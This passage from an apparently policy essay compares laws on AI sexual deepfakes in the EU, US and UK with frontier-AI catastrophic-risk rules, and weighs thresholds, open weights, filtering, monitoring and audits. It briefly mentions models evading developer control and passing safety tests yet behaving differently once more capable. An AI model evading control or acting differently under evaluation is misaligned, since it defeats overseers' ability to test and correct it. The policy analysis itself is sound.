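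Published sources partly show who brought the law about. On 20 January 2026, after the outcry over Grok, the Commission was considering adding a ban to the AI Act (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, *EU mulling ban on AI-generated non-consensual sexual images, tech chief says*, 2026). By March, the Parliament's text contained one, which *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU* (Greens/EFA, 2026) traces to an initiative by the Green group. Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM* credits "intense and sustained advocacy" by child rights organisations, which is plausible but comes from one of the advocates. The Greens also have an interest in claiming credit, though Köver too traces the ban to an initiative by MEPs. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute had asked for similar duties on developers two years earlier, but the similarity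 is not evidence that they influenced the text.

The same regulation also set back near-term harms advocates. Its main purpose was to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it, which is why Greens/EFA's *Nudifier ban* describes turning a "deregulation attempt" into a win. Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, policing and welfare, and AlgorithmWatch has spent years investigating them. European law is therefore following near-term reasoning more quickly on sexual images than on discrimination.

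### What happened when the ban took effect

The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day, according to a Politico report cited by UA.News. The prospect of the ban had not deterred most of these businesses, although the regulation had been public since July. A one-day check can't show whether the ban will work, since regulators need time to open a case and a site may withdraw once they do.

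They had some reason for confidence, because national authorities enforce most of the ban, and on that day Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed theirs, about fifteen months after the deadline. Appointments in another eleven countries were temporary, so fourteen of the 27 member states had no permanent regulator. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* had warned earlier in the year that many authorities lacked the legal powers they would need. It quotes Sadia Berdaï, of Luxembourg's data protection authority, who said, "This is not a strict prohibition", because whether the law applies depends on a system's purpose and use. Germany is further ahead. Its Federal Network Agency took on the role in the summer and, according to a report cited by Köver, has more than 40 new posts for its AI work.

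The AI Office, part of the European Commission, handles systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems inside very large online platforms. Grok on X would therefore probably fall to the AI Office. The starting point for a system inside a platform is the risk assessment that the platform must write under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. But X left Grok out of all three of its assessments. The AI Office can still open its own investigation.

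The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification app with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most 7% of that, or €140,000. On Shavell's reasoning, even this deters little if the operator does not expect to be found. An order to withdraw the product may deter such a business more than the fine.

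Many operators are outside the EU. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a system on the EU market, wherever they are based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but fines are harder to collect abroad. So the European Commission also turned to companies it can reach. On the first day, it used the DSA to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. It also published draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Until it adopts a final version, companies have to judge for themselves what "reasonable and adequate" means.

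The case for pursuing intermediaries is strong. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann et al., 2026), a study for Agora, reports a search in late September for the names of all 720 MEPs on 200 sites known for deepfake pornography. It found 50 MEPs "depicted in or associated with" such material, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The association is often loose. Eight women, about 3% of the women MEPs, had manipulated sexual images of them online at the time. Another category covers 22 MEPs who appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification tool. Metsola said 60 members had been targeted but did not give this breakdown.

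Google still returned results for ten MEPs from a site called CFAKE nearly four months after authorities had seized it. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop seized domains automatically, and they want app stores, payment providers, hosting companies and domain registrars to check whom they serve. Their supply chain argument is much like ControlAI's, with payment firms in place of cloud companies. They also want regulators to judge success by prevention rather than by the number of takedowns.

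The ban will probably do the most good with large companies, which have staff in Europe, revenue to lose and a product with lawful uses worth protecting. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, expects it at least to force them to think harder about safeguards, according to Entrevue. Smaller operators may respond better to direct pressure than first-day figures suggest. Biometric Update reports in *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators* that a UK-based provider of three of the most widely used nudification services cut off Australian users after an official warning in Australia. Those users had been making about 100,000 visits a month, and the services remained available elsewhere.

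### Marking what AI produces

A different part of the AI Act treats synthetic media as a problem of evidence and public trust. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems to mark the systems' output, whether images, audio, video or text, so that software can read the mark and detect that the content is artificial. The mark can be invisible to people, and it has to be effective and robust only as far as technically feasible. Jarovsky quotes an exemption for tools that merely assist with standard editing. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, less than half the percentage for the nudification ban.

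This duty applied from 2 August 2026 to new systems and from 2 December to those already on the market. The extra four months did not extend to the separate duties on people who publish deepfakes, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Since August, these deployers have had to tell viewers that a deepfake is artificial. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* lists this duty alongside the providers' duty to add machine-readable marks. A broadcaster that uses a deepfake of a politician in a report, for example, has to tell viewers it is artificial.

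Marking is the rule on synthetic media that the two camps come closest to agreeing on, but it does little for the colleague in the example. If the app maker obeyed the law and nobody had removed the mark, a platform could use it to recognise the picture as synthetic, but not to determine whether she had agreed to the picture. Virkkunen likewise listed transparency among the remedies that are not enough for sexual images.

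### The EU's duties for models with systemic risk

The AI Act's provisions on catastrophe apply instead to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to effects that can spread at scale. The law presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, an amount that specialised image generators seldom approach.

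The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. One way to comply is to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice, which requires every signatory to examine four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

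Much of this would be familiar to catastrophic-risk advocates. But the Act's definition of systemic risk also mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole, so it could cover AlgorithmWatch's concerns. A developer could therefore have to consider sexual deepfakes as a systemic risk if its model produced them on a large enough scale, although the four named risks don't require it to start with them.

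The maximum fine for breaking these duties is €15 million or 3% of turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, compared with up to €700 million for breaching the nudification ban. Lawmakers who ranked harms by the number of possible deaths would have set the higher fine for the systemic-risk duties. The fines probably differ because Article 5 forbids products that lawmakers consider wrong whatever their benefits, while the systemic-risk duties govern the development of products that lawmakers want to exist. Under those duties, a developer that tests carefully and reports honestly is allowed to release a model even if it still worries ControlAI.

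### Removal within 48 hours in the United States

American federal law on intimate deepfakes deals almost entirely with sharing the images rather than the tools used to make them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", meaning images made or altered by computer that a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic ones. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish such an image is also an offence.

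Since 19 May 2026, platforms that carry users' content have also had to have a removal procedure. A victim sends a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that they did not consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements and can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

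In the colleague example, the man would commit a federal crime by posting the picture but not by making it. Once the woman complained, the platform would have to act within two days. She would have no claim under this Act against the app maker or the model's developer, because it places no duty on either. She would still be better off on removal than in Europe, where Shultz and colleagues find no fixed deadline in the DSA, data protection law or the July amendments. National authorities there can order a platform to remove an illegal image, and a Commission official told MEPs that platforms can act on such orders "within hours", according to IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*. But an authority would first have to take up her case.

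People who agreed that the images were wrong disagreed about the removal duty. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the duty would lead platforms to remove lawful speech, because two days is too short to check a difficult claim and platforms would rely on filters or simply comply. Unlike US copyright law, the Act sets no penalty of its own for a false request and gives the person who posted the image no right to contest one. The group feared that politicians would use the procedure against critics, and Trump added to that fear when he told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself.

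The objection has a simple economic basis. Let p be the chance that a request is valid, F the penalty a platform expects if it ignores a valid request, and C what it loses by removing a lawful post. Removing the post is the cheaper choice whenever

**p > C / (C + F)**

Platforms that remove material in good faith are immune from liability for doing so, which makes C very small. If C were $10 and F were $50,000 (both invented figures), the threshold would be 10/50,010, so a platform would save money by removing a post even if it believed that only one request in 5,000 was genuine. If the FTC punished only one failure in a hundred, F would fall to $500 and the threshold would rise to about 2%. Careful checking would still seldom save money, though a platform that wants to keep its users' trust has reason to do some.

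Survivors replied that delay is harmful. Other people can copy an image for as long as it is up, and a later judgment can't retrieve the copies. Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate in Texas made fake nudes of her and shared them on Snapchat. They stayed online for about nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. To someone in that position, a procedure that sometimes removes the wrong picture is less bad than one that works only with a senator's help.

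The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' organisation that has campaigned for years for laws against intimate image abuse, disagreed with the survivors about the removal duty. It supported making publication a crime, but thought that false reports would flood the removal system and that a politically directed FTC might enforce the law selectively, giving victims false hope. Berry's case is a good argument against giving platforms more time, but it does not address the complaint about false requests. Congress could address that complaint without slowing removals. Platforms could remove an image within 48 hours and restore it later if the person who posted it proved the claim false, and people who knowingly lied could pay a penalty.

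### California and New York set a number

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk by number: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

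- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The law's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

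Almost no deepfake could meet this definition. A nudification app with 20,000 victims would do $1 billion of harm at the $50,000 per victim used in the earlier illustration of Shavell's model. The harm still wouldn't count, because humiliation isn't damage to property, thousands of users would have caused it in separate incidents, and a human would have asked for every image. Kamala Harris asked about a woman whose partner threatens her with deepfakes. SB 53 does not treat that case as catastrophic, so the woman has to rely on other statutes.

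In SB 53, lawmakers accepted the catastrophic-risk advocates' description of the danger, including a model that escapes human control, but not ControlAI's remedy. The law requires no licence, and a company that publishes a weak plan and follows it may be fully compliant. ControlAI's complaint that detection without enforcement is insufficient also applies to SB 53, although the state can at least punish a company for breaking its own promises. The law consists mostly of the reports and standards that Chen feared would replace stronger remedies for present harms.

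There is some evidence that organised groups influenced the bill. The youth group Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action were official sponsors, which in California means that they helped to develop the bill, including its text, and promote it. That doesn't prove that the bill would have failed without them, and Encode works on both kinds of harm.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally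 passed a version that would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, the part of the bill closest to what ControlAI wants. Congress could still override both state laws.

### Britain's offences and its missing frontier law

The man in the colleague example would break the law soonest in England and Wales. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence there to share an intimate image without consent, including one that only appears to show the person. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, it has also been an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. He would be guilty once the app had produced the nude, even if he never showed it to anyone. The penalty is a fine, a short prison sentence or both.

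The Online Safety Act also requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content on their services, and to remove such content when they become aware of it. Ofcom can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The EU's maximum percentage is lower. By October 2026, newly enacted British rules also required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours, according to Shultz and colleagues.

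The law on toolmakers is less settled. The government promised to ban nudification tools in its strategy on violence against women and girls, and the Internet Watch Foundation urged it to do so quickly in *CSA partners from around the world join forces*. Ministers chose the Crime and Policing Bill to introduce this offence, another covering AI tools built to make child sexual abuse images, and the 48-hour duty. If the 48-hour duty is now law, both offences should have been enacted with it, but offences of this kind don't apply until ministers bring them into force.

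Ofcom's existing powers fit an earlier case awkwardly. In November 2025, it fined Itai Tech, which ran the site Undress.cc, £50,000 for failing to check visitors' ages, according to Biometric Update. The age checks were meant to protect children from seeing pornography, so a site with perfect checks could have kept making fake nude images of adult women without committing that breach. The company blocked British internet addresses soon after the investigation opened, so the investigation may still have helped those women.

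No British statute deals with catastrophic risk from AI. The new government said in the July 2024 King's Speech, which set out its legislative plans, that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, but only with the companies' agreement, and it cannot stop a release. The lawmakers in ControlAI's coalition have not yet produced even a law like California's. A British company that trained a model capable of helping to build a weapon would have fewer AI-specific duties towards the state than a social network has over a picture of a woman.

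### The same questions for each law

On synthetic media, lawmakers in all three jurisdictions reasoned as near-term harms advocates do, starting from an identifiable victim who is a child or did not consent. On frontier models, the EU and the two states adopted the catastrophic-risk advocates' account of what could go wrong, but not their proposed bans and licences. The penalties differ accordingly, with prison possible for AI-generated material only under the laws on intimate images. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine in California would be 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU's 3% fine would be $600 million.

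| Law | Harm that triggers it | Who bears the duty | When it applies | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act ban on nudification systems and synthetic child abuse material | Realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent; any child sexual abuse material | Suppliers of AI systems; professional users who make such material on purpose | Before a system reaches the market, and while it is in use | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
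| EU: AI Act marking duty | People mistaking synthetic media for real | Providers of generative AI | When the system produces the content | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU: AI Act duties for models with systemic risk | Large-scale effects on health, safety, security, rights or society | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Throughout development and release | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
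| US: TAKE IT DOWN Act | Publication of an intimate image without consent | People who publish; platforms | On publication; within 48 hours of a valid request | Two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child; for platforms, civil penalties of over $50,000 per violation |
| California: SB 53 | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Large frontier developers | Before release, then after an incident | $1 million per violation |
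| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Catastrophic risk, on lines close to California's | Large frontier developers | Before release, then within 72 hours of an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| UK: Online Safety Act and intimate image offences | Creating or sharing an intimate image without consent; illegal content on platforms | People who create, request or share; platforms | On creation or request; for platforms, continuously, with removal within 48 hours | Prison for individuals; £18 million or 10% of revenue for platforms |
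| UK: frontier AI | No statute | Nobody | Not applicable | None |

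## On which policies do the two camps conflict?

The EU's systemic-risk duties and California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with very large amounts of computation. That threshold suits a law about catastrophe, but it excludes the models behind many sexual deepfakes. Campaigners also disagree about open-weight models, what public institutes should study, and how closely companies should monitor and filter people's use of AI. Lawmakers could give both sides what they want in some of these disputes, but in others one side can win only at the other's expense.

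### Computing power as a test of danger

A compute threshold applies a law to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) defends thresholds as a first filter for finding general-purpose models that may be risky. Training computation tends to rise with a model's abilities, and officials can measure it more easily than most other inputs to development. People who fear a loss of control would see a rule that covers only the largest models as regulating the right companies.

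Stable Diffusion, an image model that Stability AI released with open weights in August 2022, is a good example of what the filter lets through. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, report that its first versions became the dominant models for making non-consensual sexual images. In an online comment, the researcher Ben Cottier cites an estimate of 5 × 10²² training operations from a database kept by Epoch, a research group. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, so the gap is:

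**10²⁵ / (5 × 10²²) = 200**

Stable Diffusion used 1/200 of the computation that would have brought it under the EU's presumption, and 1/2,000 of California's 10²⁶ threshold. The estimate is second-hand, but it can be checked against the company's own account. The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* reports that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, put the training at about 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. For the estimate to be right, each chip must have averaged about 93 trillion operations a second, or 30% of the A100's rated maximum. Real training runs often achieve similar rates, so the estimate is probably about right. At the same price per operation, training a model at the EU threshold would have cost $120 million.

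If the EU lowered its threshold to 5 × 10²² operations, it would cover GPT-3, a text model from 2020 that used about six times as much, but still miss some image models. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) estimates that one open vision model, LVM-3B, used 7.6 × 10²¹ operations. Adapting an existing model takes almost no computation by comparison. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that someone can teach an image model a particular person's appearance with as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a good home computer. Even at a generous 100 trillion operations a second, that is 9 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly a hundred-millionth of the current EU threshold.

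In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) found a similar problem with the computing power needed to run models. Puri simulated campaigns of disinformation, sexual extortion, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, and estimated that ten older Nvidia chips, available on eBay for a few thousand dollars, could handle any of them. Ordinary work such as predicting protein structures, transcribing call-centre calls or training a spam filter took more computation than any of the campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the abuse would therefore stop much of the ordinary work first. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved models this small are good enough for all the campaigns, but there is little doubt that they are for sexual images.

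Thresholds also have problems in their intended use. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, far more than the few that lawmakers had in mind. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes researcher Sara Hooker's objection that such numbers may soon be obsolete. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that a developer can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it, and training thresholds do not count that computation.

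Still, the two camps have little reason to fight over thresholds. Miotti and Wasil wanted a cap on computing power for advanced AI, but the duties they proposed for deepfake tools had no threshold. The EU has enacted both rules with thresholds and rules without them. The camps conflict over priority, which matters only where a legislature passes a threshold law and considers its work on AI finished.

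### Open-weight models

The dispute over open-weight models is harder to settle, because the same feature worries both camps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that developers who publish a model's weights can't monitor how people use it, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes such releases as having "no undo button". It acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model, but warns against reading that as evidence of safety. The argument from irreversibility favors restricting release before the first disaster.

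Child protection organisations can cite existing harm rather than rely on predictions. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before. A companion article, *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026), quotes an offender on a dark web forum who admired how "uncensored" a particular model was and looked forward to the modified versions.

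Adults have similar reasons to worry. Hawkins and his co-authors found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants built to depict identifiable people, mostly on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 variants the researchers examined closely, 96% depicted women, and the targets included Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. The researchers judged each variant from its name and description and generated no images, so the study measures the supply of tools, and the number of fakes people made with them is unknown.

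On the other side, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fears that restrictions would leave AI to a few large companies. In March 2024 it joined the Center for Democracy and Technology in a letter to the US Department of Commerce defending open models. Announcing the letter, Mozilla (2024) accused companies that use the risk of misuse to justify secrecy of having "a clear agenda to stifle competition and limit oversight". Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) made the same complaint about the vetoed California bill. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* accepts that people can abuse both open and proprietary models, but argues that public scrutiny makes technology safer. The Grok episode supports the point about proprietary models, since xAI controlled the image tool throughout and could have stopped the abuse.

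*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects instead that restrictions might not work. DeepSeek, a Chinese company under severe American export controls, released an open-weight model in January 2025 that it claimed could rival the leading proprietary systems. If one country bans such releases while others continue them, it may see less of what people are doing with AI without becoming much safer. ControlAI would presumably answer that this is why it wants a treaty.

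The argument over open-weight models divides near-term harms advocates from each other at least as much as it divides them from the other camp. The Internet Watch Foundation, a children's charity, wants governments to make sure "uncensored" AI is safe by design, and reports a poll in which 82% of UK adults agreed. That demand would affect open-weight models most. By contrast, AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns against corporate power, wanted the EU's nudification ban to limit the liability of open-source developers.

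Kamachee and colleagues think that developers can substantially reduce sexual deepfakes without a ban on powerful open models. A developer can remove sexual images from the training data before release, and sites such as Civitai can refuse to host models designed for abuse. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors and new regulations, Civitai banned models of real people. Users then copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a larger repository, where some stayed up for months. Kamachee and colleagues argue that such obstacles still help because many of the people who make these fakes are unskilled teenagers. They compare this to online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated content from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%.

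Most of the conflict over image models could go away, because a model trained without sexual images can still be released openly. The conflict remains for the most capable general-purpose models. If a model could help someone build a weapon, and users could restore any ability that its developer had removed, then someone who fears catastrophe has to oppose its release, and someone who fears monopoly has to accept that a few companies keep it. *Beyond the Binary* is right that one rule shouldn't cover everything, since even among the ten most downloaded open text models on Hugging Face, some are about 400 times as large as others. The form of the restriction also matters, because a law that forbids only open release protects the companies that keep their models private, whereas the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants would stop those companies too.

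### What a public institute should study

Britain's AI Safety Institute began in 2023 with a remit that covered both camps' concerns. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office to study how to stop abusers from making child sexual abuse images with AI. The institute would "not focus on bias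 or freedom of speech".

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department was handling bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination. He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He added that the government could not ignore possible danger from the models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them.

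Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" at the removal of bias from the remit and unsure whether the government still had a plan for it. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute, replied that its focus had been on security from the start, according to Fortune (2025). Kyle insisted that the work would not change. If Hogarth and Kyle were both right, the announcement formalised the institute's existing focus, and it had never done much of what Sunak promised.

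In the new remit, the government kept the risks that police or intelligence agencies would see as their work, including present harms such as fraud and child abuse imagery, and dropped discrimination and speech. The remit therefore doesn't divide catastrophic risks from present harms. The announcement doesn't list sexual deepfakes of adults, such as the picture in the colleague example, as either kept or dropped. The criminal misuse team could study them, since it covers "a range of crime", but the announcement doesn't require it to.

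A government can test AI models for both weapons risks and discrimination, so in principle the conflict is about priority. But an institute has limited staff and money, and a body that supports new ideas is a poor substitute for one that tests models. Birtwistle's complaint would be much weaker if the government gave another body the job of testing for discrimination, along with the staff and the access to companies' systems needed to do it.

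### What filters and monitoring cost

Stable Diffusion also provides the best evidence on the effects of filtering training data. Stability AI trained the first versions on loosely filtered internet data, removed adult content for version 2, and then appears to have included it again in SDXL, released in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for sexual images made with each generation of the model.

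| Generation | Adult content in training data | Search results for sexual images | Sexual model variants | Sexual variants per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Included | Over 179,000 | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered out | 128 | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | Apparently included | Over 300,000 | 19,015 | 69 |

The fall from 179,000 to 128 probably overstates the effect of filtering, because people had largely abandoned version 2 for lawful purposes as well. Based on the last two columns, the first generation had about 76,000 non-sexual variants and the second only about 930. One user complained that version 2 was poor at celebrities and artists as well as sexual content, and Kamachee and colleagues note that other changes to the model may have contributed. The share of sexual variants still fell by more than half, which is probably a fairer measure of what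 the filter achieved. The return to unfiltered data after users complained is an argument for a legal duty to filter, because a developer that filters when others don't loses customers to them.

Filters burden lawful speech because consent isn't visible in a picture. Kamachee and colleagues explain that a model needs the same or very similar abilities to make a sexual image with someone's consent as without it. If a developer removes the ability, an adult performer can't use the model on her own photographs, and an artist may find that it draws nudes badly. In some jurisdictions the law would probably protect consensual nudification as speech. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 blocked the names of celebrities, which prevents a fake nude of a singer but can also prevent a caricature of a president. Developers can try more selective methods, such as making a finished model "unlearn" sexual content while leaving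 the rest intact, but users can partly reverse most current versions of unlearning with further training.

A company that monitors its users doesn't have to limit what its model can do, but it has to look at what people are doing with it. Take a hypothetical service that receives a million image requests a day, 1,000 of them abusive, and whose detector catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 950 abusive requests and 9,990 lawful ones, so about 91% of the people it reports or investigates will have done nothing wrong. Some of those requests will concern someone's body, health or sexuality. If the company must also verify its customers' identities, as ControlAI proposed, it will have a record of who made each one.

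Monitoring would be even more awkward for cloud companies. To learn whether a customer is running a nudification app, a provider may have to inspect the customer's data, which could turn out to be a hospital's scans. The man in the colleague example could avoid monitoring by running an open-weight model at home. Under monitoring, ordinary users lose some privacy, and most of the people caught are careless or unskilled, though in this field that may be a large group.

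ControlAI and AI Forensics both want providers to monitor use, though for different reasons, and digital-rights groups have grounds to object to both. The conflict over monitoring therefore doesn't divide the two camps from each other. The burden falls on different people depending on what is filtered. Filtering out dangerous biology inconveniences some scientists, while filtering out nudity affects artists and sex educators. A law could reduce the burden by limiting how long companies keep records, requiring a person to review a flag before the company acts against the user, and giving the user a way to appeal.

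### Measures that serve both aims

In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (2024), Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology look for policies that each camp could support for its own reasons. They recommend more expertise in government, better ways to measure what AI systems can do, independent audits, a public system for tracking incidents, disclosure by developers and clear rules on liability.

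Arkansas has already written liability into law. Under its Act 827 of April 2025, the attorney general can sue the developer or provider of an image generator that someone used to make a deepfake, if the company had no reasonable safeguards against such use. The passage that Kamachee and colleagues quote sets no compute threshold and closely resembles the negligence rule that Miotti and Wasil wanted. The rule would be much less effective against a catastrophe, for reasons that follow from Shavell's model.

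Incident reporting could also serve both camps, but what counts as a reportable incident needs to be defined carefully. A register built on SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would contain hardly any deepfakes. The developer of an open-weight model also can't report misuse that it never sees, so a useful register would need to accept reports from victims, hotlines and the police as well as companies. Arnold and Toner want such a register to have government funding and investigative powers, modelled on the system used in aviation.

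Independent testing is the best candidate for common ground, since neither camp trusts companies to assess their own systems. The underlying research also overlaps somewhat. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found that the largest group dealt with systems that fail on noisy or unusual data, a problem for both present and future products. Their search ended in November 2023 and left out online forums and most unreviewed papers, where much of the research on extinction risk appears, so the review probably overstates how much the field focuses on present systems.

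Could one audit cover both kinds of harm? Part of the method would carry over. An auditor of an open-weight model should retrain it slightly and see whether a forbidden ability comes back, whether that ability is making nudes or explaining how to culture a virus. The need is obvious, because none of the ten open-weight video developers that Kamachee and colleagues studied reported doing this for sexual content. Beyond that, the two audits would differ in most of the ways that matter:

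| | Audit for sexual deepfakes | Audit for catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Models to test | Any realistic image or video generator, however small | The most capable general-purpose models |
| Main test | Ask for sexual images of real people, before and after retraining | Look for dangerous knowledge, hacking ability and attempts to evade control |
| Knowledge the auditor needs | Image abuse, child protection, criminal law | Biology, computer security, the behaviour of advanced models |
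| Evidence of failure | The image itself | Often an indirect sign that experts may dispute |

The obstacles to auditing also differ. An auditor who makes child abuse images to test whether a model can produce them may be committing a crime unless the law makes an exception, as the EU's ban does. A model audited for catastrophic risk could pass every existing test and still behave differently once it became more capable or had more freedom to act.

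Although no single test can cover every kind of harm, a single auditing system is feasible. Arnold and Toner suggest an AI counterpart to the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Such a board could license auditors, protect their independence and guarantee their access, while specialists ran separate tests for each kind of harm. It should publish the results for each harm separately. Otherwise, a company could advertise a model as independently audited because it had passed the weapons tests, even if it still made fake nude images of real people on request.

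## Does talk of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

A legislature will fund separate audits of sexual deepfakes and of weapons risks only if it cares enough about both, and many near-term harms advocates think warnings about extinction make that less likely. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

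This distraction argument is a causal claim, so it holds only if governments neglect present harms more than they would have without the talk of extinction. Showing that people talk a lot about extinction, or that governments neglect present harms, does not prove it.

Present harms can get more attention even when extinction takes up a larger share of the conversation. Suppose a legislature spends 100 hours a year on AI, 80 of them on present harms. Alarmed by talk of extinction, it doubles the total to 200 hours and splits them equally between present harms and extinction. The share for present harms falls from 80% to 50%, but the time spent on them rises from 80 hours to 100. Present harms lose attention only if their share multiplied by the total falls.

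"Attention" can mean several things here. Talk of catastrophe might make the public less worried about present harms, take up legislators' time, or attract money and skilled people that would otherwise have gone to addressing those harms. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one could be true without the others.

### What extinction headlines do to public concern

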